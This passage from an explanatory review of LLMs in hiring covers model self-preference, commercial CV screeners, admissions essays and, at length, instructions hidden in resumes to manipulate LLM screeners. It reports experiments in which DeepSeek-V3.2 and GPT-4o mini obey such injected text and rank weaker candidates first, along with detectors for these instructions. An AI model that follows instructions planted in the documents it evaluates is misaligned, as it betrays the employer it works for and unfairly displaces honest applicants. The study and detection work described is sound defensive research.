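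When Pagan and colleagues' judges saw both the CV and the cover letter, the largest self-preference was 0.22 points on the ten-point scale, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none. On CVs alone, the judges scored the better-matched half of the candidates 2.25 points above the rest, about ten times the largest self-preference. Seeing the CV also weakened the judges' shared preferences for certain writers. The most popular model's advantage fell from 0.45 points with the letter alone to 0.12 with both documents.

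Small differences can still change a shortlist when candidates are close together. In the study's most extreme case, the 25 stronger candidates for each job all used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, the difference in models pushed 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top half. About another two would have dropped out even if everyone had used the same model. Real applicants don't divide so neatly, so the usual effect should be smaller.

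Given these results, applicants seem unlikely to gain a large advantage by using the same model as the employer, at least where the judge sees a full CV and a job posting. The results are much weaker evidence about applicants who write without an LLM, because an LLM wrote every letter in the study.

### Commercial screening products

Employers mostly buy screening software rather than directly asking a language model to choose between two paragraphs. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two such products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The campaign group applied for invented jobs as a technologist and a legal officer, using CVs written by its researchers and CVs from ChatGPT. Both products scored the ChatGPT CVs higher, even though these left out the names of employers and universities that the human CVs included.

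This shows that a preference for ChatGPT's CVs can persist in a real product that scores applicants against a job, but not that the products preferred AI writing as such. Privacy International had pasted the entire job listing into ChatGPT, while the human CVs only listed education and work experience. Only the ChatGPT CVs were therefore tailored to the job, and a keyword counter would probably have preferred them too. The test also covered only two jobs, and both products sometimes gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

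Talenteria (2026) replied that it does not intentionally favour CVs written by AI and that it scores CVs against job-related criteria. It acknowledged that heavily tailoring a CV to the wording of a job description can affect how the CV comes across. A fairer test would add a third CV, tailored to the same listing by hand. If it scored as well as ChatGPT's, the products would be rewarding the match with the listing, and applicants could get the same advantage without an LLM.

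## Hidden keywords and hidden instructions in resumes

Hidden text in a resume can be either data, such as skills, work experience or requirements copied from the job posting, or an instruction to the employer's LLM on how to judge the candidate. Security researchers often call both prompt injection, but the two kinds affect different parts of the screening software.

Hiding keywords in a resume is an older trick than hiding instructions. In PennWest's *I Had To Reject The Application* (2022), published four weeks before ChatGPT's release, a recruiter says that it has been circulating for years. It targets keyword matching, which gives an accountant credit for "regulatory reporting" even if no person can see the phrase in her file. A hidden instruction works only if an LLM reads the text and makes a judgement, because a program that only matches keywords can't follow it.

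Many products combine the two methods. If an LLM sorts the resume into fields and fixed code computes the score, a skill listed in hidden text can go in the skills field, but a hidden instruction fits no field and may be lost. An LLM that reads the whole resume and rates the candidate could respond to either one.

### How common hidden text is

The largest count comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, by Mohan Zhang and colleagues at several American universities and hireEZ, which sells recruiting software. They searched 196,682 resumes in two collections. One, from hireEZ's candidate-matching product, covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other, from employers' applicant tracking systems, went back to July 2019. Their detector flagged 1.19% of the first and 0.91% of the second.

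Of the flagged resumes, 90.5% in the first collection and 95.7% in the second contained only data, most often lists of skills. The rest, roughly 140 resumes, or one in 1,400 of all those collected, contained instructions. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University's announcement of the study, Kingery (2026) writes that at least 1% of resumes contained hidden instructions, which is more than ten times too high. In *RAPIDS*, Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026) looked only for instructions in resumes at the job site Indeed and estimated that at least 0.01%, or one in 10,000, contain them.

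According to The Star, the hiring company Greenhouse estimates that 1% of resumes in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of the resumes it scans with AI. Neither figure comes with a definition, so the companies may be counting different things.

In the tracking-system collection, the share of flagged resumes stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer collection, the share fell from around 1.5% to 1.0%. Kingery reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025, but this must refer to the number of resumes with hidden text, not their share. If the share fell by a third while the number rose sevenfold, hireEZ's product was handling about ten times as many resumes.

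Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that fear of getting caught caused the later fall. However, most of the hidden text was keywords, which applicants could have learned about elsewhere. Rumage (2025) reports in the Built In article *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* that the trick of hiding a copy of the job description spread on TikTok in 2024. Fortune (2024) described hidden keywords as an old trick that had resurfaced.

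Differences between industries were small. The technology and media industry had by far the most cases, mainly because so many of the applicants worked there. Its rates in the two collections, 1.26% and 1.04%, were close to average. Marketing and project management were above average in both. People with doctorates had a rate of just under 0.6%, based on only 12 cases.

### How reliable the count is

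Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. One looks for hard-to-see text in the file, then asks GPT-5 whether it is a deliberate attempt to manipulate the screener. The other gives GPT-5 images of the pages along with the extracted text and asks which text is missing from the images. The researchers ran both on 62,029 resumes from the newer collection and checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Resumes | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
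|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden-text detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The full count used the hidden-text detector, which was far cheaper to run. About 86% of the resumes it flagged were real cases, so about 280 of its 2,030 detections were probably false alarms. These typically came from decorative text that matched the background, watermark fragments left by file converters, and unusual headers and footers.

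The researchers call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but it includes these false alarms and would be about 0.9% without them. The true share could still be higher. A check of 100 unflagged resumes found no misses, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3%. Three percent of 61,151 is over 1,800 resumes, more than twice as many as the detectors correctly found. The evidence for the newer collection is consistent with a true share of about 1% to 4%. Nobody checked the older collection by hand.

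False alarms may also distort the comparison between occupations. Arts and design had one of the highest rates, though this was based on few cases. Designers are probably more likely than most applicants to put decorative text on a resume.

The study can't show whether hidden text helped anyone. The data included no hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the text on live systems because they didn't want to harm real applicants.

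### What happens when more applicants do it

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured the effect on rankings in an artificial setting. They gave a model ten invented resumes for an IT support job that required five years of experience, and had it rank them from first to tenth without ties. In some pools, every candidate had the same experience. In others, half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five.

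The researchers then added a sentence to one resume and reran the ranking 100 times for each setting. One version praised the candidate in general terms, and the other told the model to put the candidate above everyone else. Neither added a qualification to the resume. The table shows the average number of places the candidate gained and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which the candidate rose.

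| Model | Candidate | Praise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Equal to the others | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stronger, mixed pool | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Weaker, mixed pool | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Equal to the others | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Stronger, mixed pool | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Weaker, mixed pool | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

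Among equal candidates, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the one with the extra praise up 4.2 places out of a possible 4.5, since equal candidates start in 5.5th place on average. GPT-4o mini mostly ignored praise but often followed the instruction. One of its figures for praise among equal candidates may be wrong, because an average gain of 0.6 places from only 7% of rounds requires jumps of more than eight places.

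The gains shrank as more candidates added the sentence, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 they approached zero once about 80% had done so. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose that $k$ of ten equal candidates add the sentence and the model ranks all of them above the rest. Compared with a pool in which nobody adds it, each of them gains an average of

$$5.5-\frac{k+1}{2}=\frac{10-k}{2}$$

places. One candidate alone gains 4.5 places, five gain 2.5 each, and ten gain nothing.

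Candidates still have a reason to cheat. In the same example, if $k$ candidates add the sentence, each candidate who leaves it out falls by $k/2$ places, which is half a place if one rival adds it and four places if eight do. Adding the sentence leaves a candidate 4.5 places higher than leaving it out, however many others have added it. Baxi and colleagues didn't report what happened to candidates who left the sentence out, but one candidate can't move up a ranking unless another moves down.

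### Weaker candidates near the cut-off

In the mixed pools, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved weaker candidates up 6.5 places when they used the instruction, and stronger candidates up 2.0. Most of that difference arises because the stronger candidates started in about third place and could rise only two places, while the weaker ones started in about eighth and could rise seven. With the instruction, the model ranked both groups at or near the top almost every time.

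The consequences for the employer are very different, though. If she interviews the top five, a candidate with ten years of experience who rises from third to first would have had an interview anyway. A candidate with five years who rises from eighth to first takes an interview from somebody with twice the experience.

When the effect is smaller, it matters most for candidates just below the cut-off. If the top five get interviews, rising two places helps the candidate ranked sixth but not the one ranked tenth. In a large pool, many candidates near the cut-off will have similar scores, so even a slight boost could get one of them an interview. They also have more reason to try hidden text than people who expect an interview anyway.

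Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, but this seems to understate the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, even with plain praise. The weaker candidates rose in 41% of rounds, and their average gain of 3.0 places across all rounds means that they rose by an average of at least seven places when the praise worked. Any candidate who rises seven places in this pool finishes in the top three.

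Real screening may be less vulnerable than this. The researchers put the sentence directly into the text that the model read, whereas a real parser might have dropped it. The candidates also differed in little else, so even a slight preference could decide their ranking. The test covered one job and two models, one of them small and from 2024. Stronger models aren't necessarily safe, though. Augey and colleagues cite 2025 research in which hidden instructions worked against frontier models.

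A higher rank also helps only if the recruiter uses the ranking. People Matters cites Nathalia Aryani, a human resources director at the property company Terra Vista, as saying that recruiters often review applications in batches and stop once they have enough suitable candidates. Stopping early makes an applicant's score matter more if recruiters start at the top of a ranked list, but a better score doesn't help if they read applications in order of arrival.

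### Applicants who credit hidden prompts with interviews

The best-known success story, told in The Star, is about a psychology graduate who got one interview from roughly 60 applications. She then added hidden instructions and got six interviews from roughly 30 more, one of which led to a job. If the instructions had no effect and each application had the same chance, a split at least this lopsided would happen about once in 200 times, so her case, looked at alone, is unlikely to be luck.

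But reporters didn't pick her at random. If 1,000 people had tried a useless trick and each got as many interviews overall as she did, about five of them would have had results this good by chance. She also sent the second batch later, possibly to different kinds of employers, and she couldn't know which of them used an LLM. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, got five interview invitations within days of adding an instruction, but the story doesn't give the number of earlier applications for comparison. At least one recruiter rejected him after finding the instruction.

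People in the industry are mostly sceptical that hidden instructions work, but they have no measurements either. In *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), ManpowerGroup's Max Leaming calls the odds of success "incredibly slim" and says they were better two years earlier. The recruiting consultant Mike Peditto can't think of a legitimate tracking system it would work on. Both have reasons to discourage the practice, and ManpowerGroup has admitted that some instructions got through and were found only later.

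The anecdotes and the experiment are compatible, because a hidden instruction could help a lot with an employer who pastes resumes into a chatbot and do nothing with one whose software extracts a list of skills. Peditto believes very few companies paste resumes into a chatbot, but nobody has published a count.

### Employers' responses and false alarms

Many recruiters reject applicants they catch hiding text in resumes. Natalie Park, who recruits for the software company Commercetools, told The New York Times that she finds hidden text almost every week and turns those candidates down. Louis Taylor, the British recruiter who found a hidden instruction in an engineer's resume, said that some managers see the trick as a stroke of genius, but the engineer didn't get the job.

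Larger companies have automated the search for hidden text. HireEZ now runs both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors in its products, though Kingery reports that people make all of its final screening decisions. General-purpose security tools are a poor substitute because they look for instructions, and hidden skills look like ordinary resume text. When Zhang and colleagues tested three of these tools, two missed at least 93% of cases and the third flagged nearly every resume.

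Indeed's system uses a small model to check every resume for instructions and a larger model to check the suspicious ones. On 1,945 real resumes, the best version caught 165 of the 168 that contained instructions and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 1,777.

Hidden instructions are so rare that most flags could be wrong even with results this good. If one resume in 10,000 contains an instruction, a million resumes include 100 of them, and the system would catch about 98. At a false alarm rate of 3 in 1,777, it would also flag about 1,700 innocent applicants, or 17 for every real case. The true ratio may be much lower, because one in 10,000 is a minimum and the harmless resumes in the test may have looked more suspicious than most. Augey and colleagues warn that systematic errors in a fully automated hiring system could keep people from getting jobs.

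Even a correct detection doesn't show who hid the text. Tianlong Chen, one of Zhang's co-authors and formerly hireEZ's chief AI scientist, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates that already contained it. Leaming told Dodds that recruiters or resume services might add hidden text, since some of them earn money when a candidate gets the job.

The harm from wrongly flagging an applicant depends mostly on what the employer does next. If the software deletes the hidden text and scores the rest, it removes any unfair advantage and does almost no harm to an innocent applicant. If the employer rejects everyone the software flags, some people will lose a chance at a job because of a watermark or a template they downloaded.

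## How human reviewers respond to the same tailoring

A fair test of whether software responds to wording more than recruiters do would give both the same pairs of applications, with each pair stating the same facts in different words.

It would also need a common scale. Suppose a recruiter marks the accountant's resume out of 5 and a model marks it out of 100. After an LLM polishes it, the recruiter's mark rises by 0.2 and the model's by 3. To compare these, we can ask how much each mark rises when she gains a real qualification, such as SQL. If $w$ is the average gain from better wording and $q$ is the average gain from one more required qualification, then

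$$\text{relative framing sensitivity}=\frac{w}{q}.$$

If SQL adds 0.5 to the recruiter's score and 10 to the model's, the ratio of wording's effect to SQL's effect is 0.4 for the recruiter and 0.3 for the model, so wording affects the recruiter's score more relative to SQL.

None of the studies in this section does all of this. The self-preference study showed people and models the same summaries, but its sample was small.

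### Cover letters with and without ChatGPT

Two experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), which the *Journal of Labor Economics* has accepted, come closer. In spring 2024, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The students had an hour, and the best three letters won prizes of up to €500. The researchers gave about half of the students, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT 3.5, and 95% of that group used it. Two recruiters from the company then graded each letter without knowing whether the student had access.

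Letters from students with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, which was significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. Weak letters gained the most. The researchers also had ChatGPT grade the letters by the same criteria, without telling it which ones it had helped write. The table gives the gain from access to ChatGPT, in standard deviations.

| Part of the letter | Graded by recruiters | Graded by ChatGPT |
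|---|---|---|
| Whole letter | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Layout and clarity | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Introduction | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Experience | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Motivation | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Closing | 0.28 | 0.38 |

ChatGPT gave its own letters higher marks, which Abbas Nejad and colleagues call a "concerning bias", but the recruiters also preferred those letters, by nearly as much. The recruiters' gain of 0.22 standard deviations has a margin of error of about 0.23, so chance could easily explain the difference between the two graders. Any random scatter in the recruiters' marks would also reduce their figure, because it increases the standard deviation that the gain is divided by.

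A clearer difference is that ChatGPT was far more generous than the recruiters. It gave 88% of the letters written without its help a high chance of an interview, while only 28% of the recruiters' ratings were that high. An employer who relied on ChatGPT's yes-or-no answers would have ruled out few applicants.

This is the closest thing to a fair test in hiring, and it gives little reason to think that ChatGPT rewarded the help more than recruiters did. But different students wrote the two sets of letters, so the content varied along with the wording. The researchers also didn't measure how much an extra qualification would have raised either grader's marks.

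### Why better letters brought no more invitations

The recruiters also rated how likely they were to invite each student to an interview, on a scale of 1 to 5. Access to ChatGPT made no detectable difference to these ratings. Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute this to which parts of the letter ChatGPT improved. It mainly helped the introduction and the closing, while interview ratings were most closely linked to the section on motivation, followed by layout and clarity.

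Students asked ChatGPT for help with motivation in nearly three quarters of the recorded conversations, but it had no information about why a student wanted to work at Philips unless the student provided it. The letters had about 8 language errors instead of 12, but they also had longer words and scored 12% lower on a standard measure of readability, so the effects on clarity may have cancelled out.

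The explanation is plausible, but the study is too small to confirm it. The closing's estimated link with interview ratings (0.47) was almost as strong as that of layout and clarity (0.53), though only the latter was statistically significant. Multiplying each section's improvement by the strength of its link and adding the results gives a larger expected gain in interview ratings than the study observed, so the pattern of improvements doesn't really explain why there was no gain.

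ChatGPT may well have affected interview ratings. The best estimate is a 28% increase in the odds of a higher rating, but the margin of error runs from a decrease of about a quarter to more than a doubling. Van Inwegen and colleagues needed almost 200,000 workers to detect an 8% increase in hiring, and an effect of that size would be too small to detect among 137 students.

### What changed when recruiters knew about ChatGPT

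In the second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues paid 401 recruiters, most of them British, to each grade five letters from a set of twelve. They told one group nothing about ChatGPT, told another that some of the letters had been written with it, and told a third which ones. The second group also had to guess which letters were written with ChatGPT, and was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

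Knowing which letters were written with ChatGPT's help didn't change the average grade. But the recruiters who knew were more likely to give unaided letters a high chance of an interview than aided ones. The researchers conclude that recruiters reward applicants who don't use ChatGPT, rather than penalising those who do, and that this mostly benefits the best writers.

The detailed results for the best letters make this less convincing. Recruiters who knew nothing about ChatGPT graded the best unaided letters 0.48 standard deviations above the best ChatGPT letters. The gap was 0.44 among recruiters who knew which letters were which, so full knowledge didn't widen it. This top third contained only two letters of each kind, and the gap may just reflect those four.

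Recruiters who knew only that some letters were written with ChatGPT's help differed from the other groups. They gave the best unaided letters lower interview ratings than the uninformed group did, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Vague suspicion may therefore hurt people who write well without help, and telling recruiters which applicants used ChatGPT may simply undo this harm.

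Abbas Nejad and colleagues also modeled what happens when employers can't tell who used an LLM. A worker of ability $s$ sends a letter of quality $s+e$, where $e$ is luck, or $h(s+e)$ if she uses an LLM. The function $h$ improves weak letters more than strong ones. Based on the first experiment, they set the slope of $h$ at 0.61, so two letters that would have been one point apart end up 0.61 apart. As on Freelancer.com, employers in the model discount every letter that might have been written with an LLM, and some workers end up in the wrong jobs.

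In the model, this reduces total output by about 0.4% when half of applicants use an LLM and by up to 0.8% when about 80% do. The loss falls to zero when everyone uses one, because employers can then infer each letter's original quality. They can do this only if an LLM improves every letter of a given quality by the same known amount. If it helps some applicants more than others for reasons employers can't see, they can't fully reverse its effect.

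### Whether readers can still recognise experience

Nobody knew which of the Dutch students would have been good employees, so the experiments can't show whether the recruiters' judgements were right. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, avoided this problem by asking readers whether the writer had experience in a particular field, which the researchers could check.

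In 2023, researchers recruited 343 writers online. Some had worked in either data science or management consulting and wrote job applications. Others had been entrepreneurs in either retail or education and wrote pitches to investors. Each person wrote for both their own field and the unfamiliar one, first without ChatGPT and then with it. The researchers then gave eight texts each to 801 people with hiring or investing experience and told them which texts had been written with ChatGPT's help. These readers rated each text's quality from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that its writer had experience in the field.

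This study comes closer than the Dutch one to a fair test of human reviewers, because the same people wrote with and without ChatGPT. It also gives a rough estimate of the ratio at the start of this section. ChatGPT raised the average quality rating by 0.12 points and real experience raised it by 0.16, so $w/q$ is about 0.75, meaning presentation mattered to these readers about three-quarters as much as experience. But ChatGPT changed the topics of some texts as well as the wording. No model graded the texts, so we can't compare this ratio with one for a model.

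The readers liked the ChatGPT texts more, but their average estimate of the chance that the writer had experience stayed at 45%.

A reader's error is $(e-p)^2$, where $e$ is 1 if the writer has experience and 0 if not, and $p$ is the reader's estimate of the probability that the writer has experience. A reader who says 70% has an error of 0.09 if the writer is experienced and 0.49 if not. Cowgill and colleagues report that access to ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%, but the average error rose only from 0.304 to 0.308, a difference that chance could explain.

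The 9% comes from averaging the logarithms of the errors, which gives great weight to small errors. A rise from 0.01 to 0.09 counts as much as a rise from 0.09 to 0.81. The 4% measures the readers' uncertainty, using $p(1-p)$, regardless of whether they were right. With ChatGPT, the readers mostly became less sure of themselves. The share of estimates that were confident and correct fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%.

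The readers were also inaccurate without ChatGPT. Answering 50% every time would have produced an average error of 0.25, which is lower than the readers' error with or without ChatGPT. They put the chance that the writer was experienced above 60% for 36% of the texts by experienced writers and 32% of those by inexperienced ones. Even without ChatGPT, the texts revealed very little about experience. The readers seem to have recognized this, since they said they would pay about $39 for further checks on a ChatGPT text and $37 for the others.

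For writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT seems to have made readers more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues explain this with a model in which the quality of a text is

$$s=a+e_n+G\,e_g+\epsilon,$$

where $a$ is effort, $e_n$ is expertise, $\epsilon$ is luck, and $e_g$ is the boost from ChatGPT, which applies only if it is available ($G=1$). If the boost is much larger for experts, their texts pull away from everyone else's and readers can recognise them more easily. If non-experts gain somewhat more, the texts become harder to tell apart.

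The estimated covariance between expertise and the boost was 0.056 for writers from non-English-speaking countries and −0.034 for the rest. This may be because a consultant with weak English has more to say that ChatGPT can help her express than a beginner with weak English does. However, the improvement was clear only in the logarithm of the errors, and the change in readers' uncertainty did not differ significantly between the two groups of writers.

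### When people and models rate the same resumes

Other studies compare how people and models rate the same applicants, without changing the wording of their applications. In *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues (2025) used 736 real resumes sent to 20 job openings in project management, accounting, sales and engineering. GPT-4 Turbo and a group of human raters scored each resume from 1 to 5 on work experience, skills, education and certifications.

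The correlation between their scores was 0.57 for work experience, 0.41 for education, 0.38 for skills and 0.34 for certifications. The human raters were eight students. On a sample of 60 resumes, their scores had correlations of about 0.9 with those of three experienced recruiters, but the students had learned the task partly from those recruiters' examples.

Weak agreement between people and the model doesn't show which of them judges applicants better. Suppose people's ratings have a correlation of $a$ with how well applicants would do the job, and the model's have a correlation of $b$. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is $ab$. The 0.38 for skills could equally mean that people are excellent judges ($a=0.95$) and the model is poor ($b=0.4$), that the reverse is true, or that both are mediocre at about 0.62. Only data on job performance could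 settle this, and the study had none. Strong agreement wouldn't prove that either is accurate, because both could be overrating polished resumes.

Vaishampayan and colleagues reviewed the cases where the students' and GPT-4's scores differed by at least two points, and traced about 70% of them to different scoring rules rather than different judgments of the applicants. For instance, if a job required no certifications and the applicant had none, the students gave a 3 and GPT-4 gave a 1. The students had met to agree on such rules, but GPT-4 had not been given them. When it was given step-by-step instructions and an example, its certification scores exactly matched the students' on 122 of 198 sampled resumes, up from 34.

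In other cases, one side was plainly wrong. GPT-4 sometimes misread a posting that asked for a bachelor's degree as asking only for a high school diploma. It was less clear who was right about a project manager whose resume didn't mention Word or Excel. GPT-4 gave the applicant credit for both, on the grounds that anyone with five years in the job would know them, while the students gave a lower mark. If GPT-4's guess was right, it had made up for the applicant's failure to tailor the resume.

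*Reading Between the Lines* (Cohen, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes these students as recruiters, which makes the comparison sound stronger than it was. In the paper's own experiment, models received modest, plain and boastful versions of resumes for the same careers. GPT-4 identified the right seniority level for 78.6% of the resumes, slightly less often than a simple program based on word counts. But the instructions for the boastful versions also asked for inflated job titles and longer employment, so the facts changed along with the tone, and no people rated the resumes.

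*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. They varied skills, experience, price, reputation and other attributes independently, so they could calculate how much each one affected the score. They propose showing the same profiles to recruiters, which would give $q$ for both the model and the recruiters. Adding a second version of each profile, with the same facts in different words, would also give $w$.

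### Spelling, self-promotion and prestige

Recruiters reacted to presentation long before LLMs. In an experiment that Sterkens and colleagues published in 2023, 445 recruiters were 18.5 percentage points less likely to invite an applicant whose resume was full of spelling errors, and 7.3 points less likely if it had only a few, partly because they took errors as a sign of lower mental ability and less care. That inference may be reasonable for a copy editor, but much less so for a welder or someone writing in a second language.

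Confident self-presentation also works on people. In 2009, Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi pooled earlier research on job interviews and found that tactics such as self-promotion were more closely linked to interviewers' ratings than to later job performance. Kharchenko and colleagues found that the language models they tested marked down answers containing "I think". Those models may have learned a preference for confidence that interviewers already had.

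Prestige is a different kind of cue because a university's name is a fact and can carry real information. But Lauren Rivera's 2011 study of elite banks, law firms and consultancies found that evaluators cared more about a university's prestige than about what applicants had learned there. Applicants who move a famous university to the top of their resumes are tailoring them to such readers.

People and models can also differ in how they rate demographic groups. In Vaishampayan and colleagues' study, the students' average ratings of work experience differed by 0.77 standard deviations between Asian and white applicants, while GPT-4's differed by 0.33. For certifications, the gap between men and women was 0.03 in the students' ratings and 0.38 in GPT-4's. Neither pattern proves bias, because the applicants may have differed in experience and certifications, but it would be a mistake to assume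 that the human ratings are correct.

### When recruiters see the model's recommendation

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. If recruiters and models make different mistakes, each could catch some of the other's. This requires recruiters to judge applicants independently, but they usually see the model's assessment first.

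Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much an AI screener's verdict affects human reviewers, as described in Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The 528 participants completed 1,526 screening tasks. In each task, they had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Each resume came with an AI recommendation for or against an interview. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, indicated the candidates' race, and the researchers made some sets of recommendations favour one racial group.

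Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. They chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time when the recommendations were severely biased. Even participants who thought the AI was poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. Norton's headline calls them recruiters, but the article calls them participants, and experienced recruiters may be harder to sway.

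This experiment is only indirect evidence about tailoring, because its recommendations favoured a race, not a style of writing. But if people adopt a preference that controversial, they will probably also adopt one for smooth prose, which is much harder to notice.

A rough calculation shows how much protection this would remove. If people left alone split their choices evenly, following the AI blindly in 80% of cases and using their own judgement in the rest would produce a 90% rate of agreement with it. Suppose a model recommends 100 weak applicants because of their wording, and a recruiter working alone would catch 60 of them. If she follows the model blindly 80% of the time, she catches only 12.

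The Brookings essay *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop therefore fall short. Making reviewers more alert is a partial remedy. Participants who first took an implicit association test chose the candidates the AI was biased against 13% more often, and the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests including such tests in hiring training. It's unclear whether a test about race would make anyone more alert to wording.

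Vaishampayan and colleagues suggest having people rate resumes before they see the model's scores, then look again at the resumes where the ratings and scores disagree. This would keep the human check independent, but someone would have to read every resume, which employers bought the software to avoid.

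## Admissions essays written with AI and scored by people or machines

Admissions essays are useful for studying how people react to AI writing, because people still make the decisions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help. From 2023, the statement also ruled out generative AI.

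### How many applicants use AI

The researchers ran every essay through GPTZero, a commercial detector that classifies text as AI-written, human or mixed. They counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero labeled it that way with high confidence, which should mean that AI produced most of the text. They repeated the analysis with a second detector, Pangram. The table shows the share of applicants with at least one essay of each kind.

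| Year | AI-written (GPTZero) | AI-written (Pangram) | AI-written or mixed (GPTZero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% | 38.2% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% | 62.6% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% | 71.5% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT the day before the 2022 deadline, so almost all the essays flagged in the first three years must be false alarms. There were so few that false alarms can't explain the later rise unless people have since started to write more like chatbots. The detectors' results differ on whether most applicants in 2025 sent an AI-written essay, and Pangram's share is below half. Many applicants used AI for only some of their essays, and GPTZero classed 29% of all essays in 2025 as AI-written.

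In 2025, 69.3% of international applicants sent at least one AI-written essay, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. Earlier research found that detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers' work as AI-written more often, but Isley and colleagues found no sign of this in the essays from before ChatGPT. AI use was not concentrated among applicants with low verbal scores on the GRE, a graduate admissions test.

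Applicants admit to much less than this. Isley and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 30% of college applicants said they had used AI to help with their personal essays, and 6% of all applicants said they had used it to produce a final draft. The gap may arise partly because the survey covered a different group of people, but applicants also have an obvious reason not to admit using AI.

### Better grammar and somewhat better content

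Isley and colleagues measured quality by having an LLM, GPT-5 mini, mark every essay from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Three are mechanical: grammar, style and clarity. For grammar, for example, an essay with at most one surface error got 5, and one with 11 or more got 1. The other four concern substance: answering the question, a distinctive voice, commitment to public service, and leadership. The researchers then combined the seven marks into one score, with weights chosen to match ratings by five of the programme's admissions officers.

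Essay scores rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of better writing mechanics, and international applicants improved most. By 2025 their gains in mechanics were about twice those of domestic applicants, even after adjusting for changes in who applied. Substance improved less, and that improvement is harder to credit to AI because scores for leadership, public service and answering the question had started to rise before ChatGPT.

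Under these weights, one extra mark on each of the three mechanical qualities raised the predicted staff rating by about 0.5 points on a six-point scale, compared with about 1.0 point for one extra mark on each of the four substantive qualities.

### Why better essays didn't help

In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay an applicant sent to the programme was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap reflects other differences between the applicants. When Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 measures from the application files, including grades, test scores, work history and letters of recommendation, the gap shrank to 1.5 points per essay. AI users sent an average of 2.3 AI-written essays, so the adjusted gap for a typical user was about 3.5 points.

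Adjusting for essay quality as well raised the penalty to 2.6 points per essay, or 6.0 for a typical user. AI use improves the essay, which helps the applicant's chances, but it may also make readers suspicious, which hurts them. The first estimate includes both effects, while the second is larger because it compares essays of equal quality and so leaves out the benefit of the improvement. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the improvement in an essay raised the applicant's chances by about 1.1 points, and using AI otherwise lowered them by 2.6.

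The 1.5 figure matters more to an applicant deciding whether to use AI, because she would get the better essay along with the suspicion. The 2.6 figure is also less reliable because it compares equally good essays. An applicant who had AI's help would probably have written a worse essay without it, so the comparison is between a weaker writer and a stronger one. Part of the penalty may therefore come from weaknesses that readers noticed elsewhere in the application.

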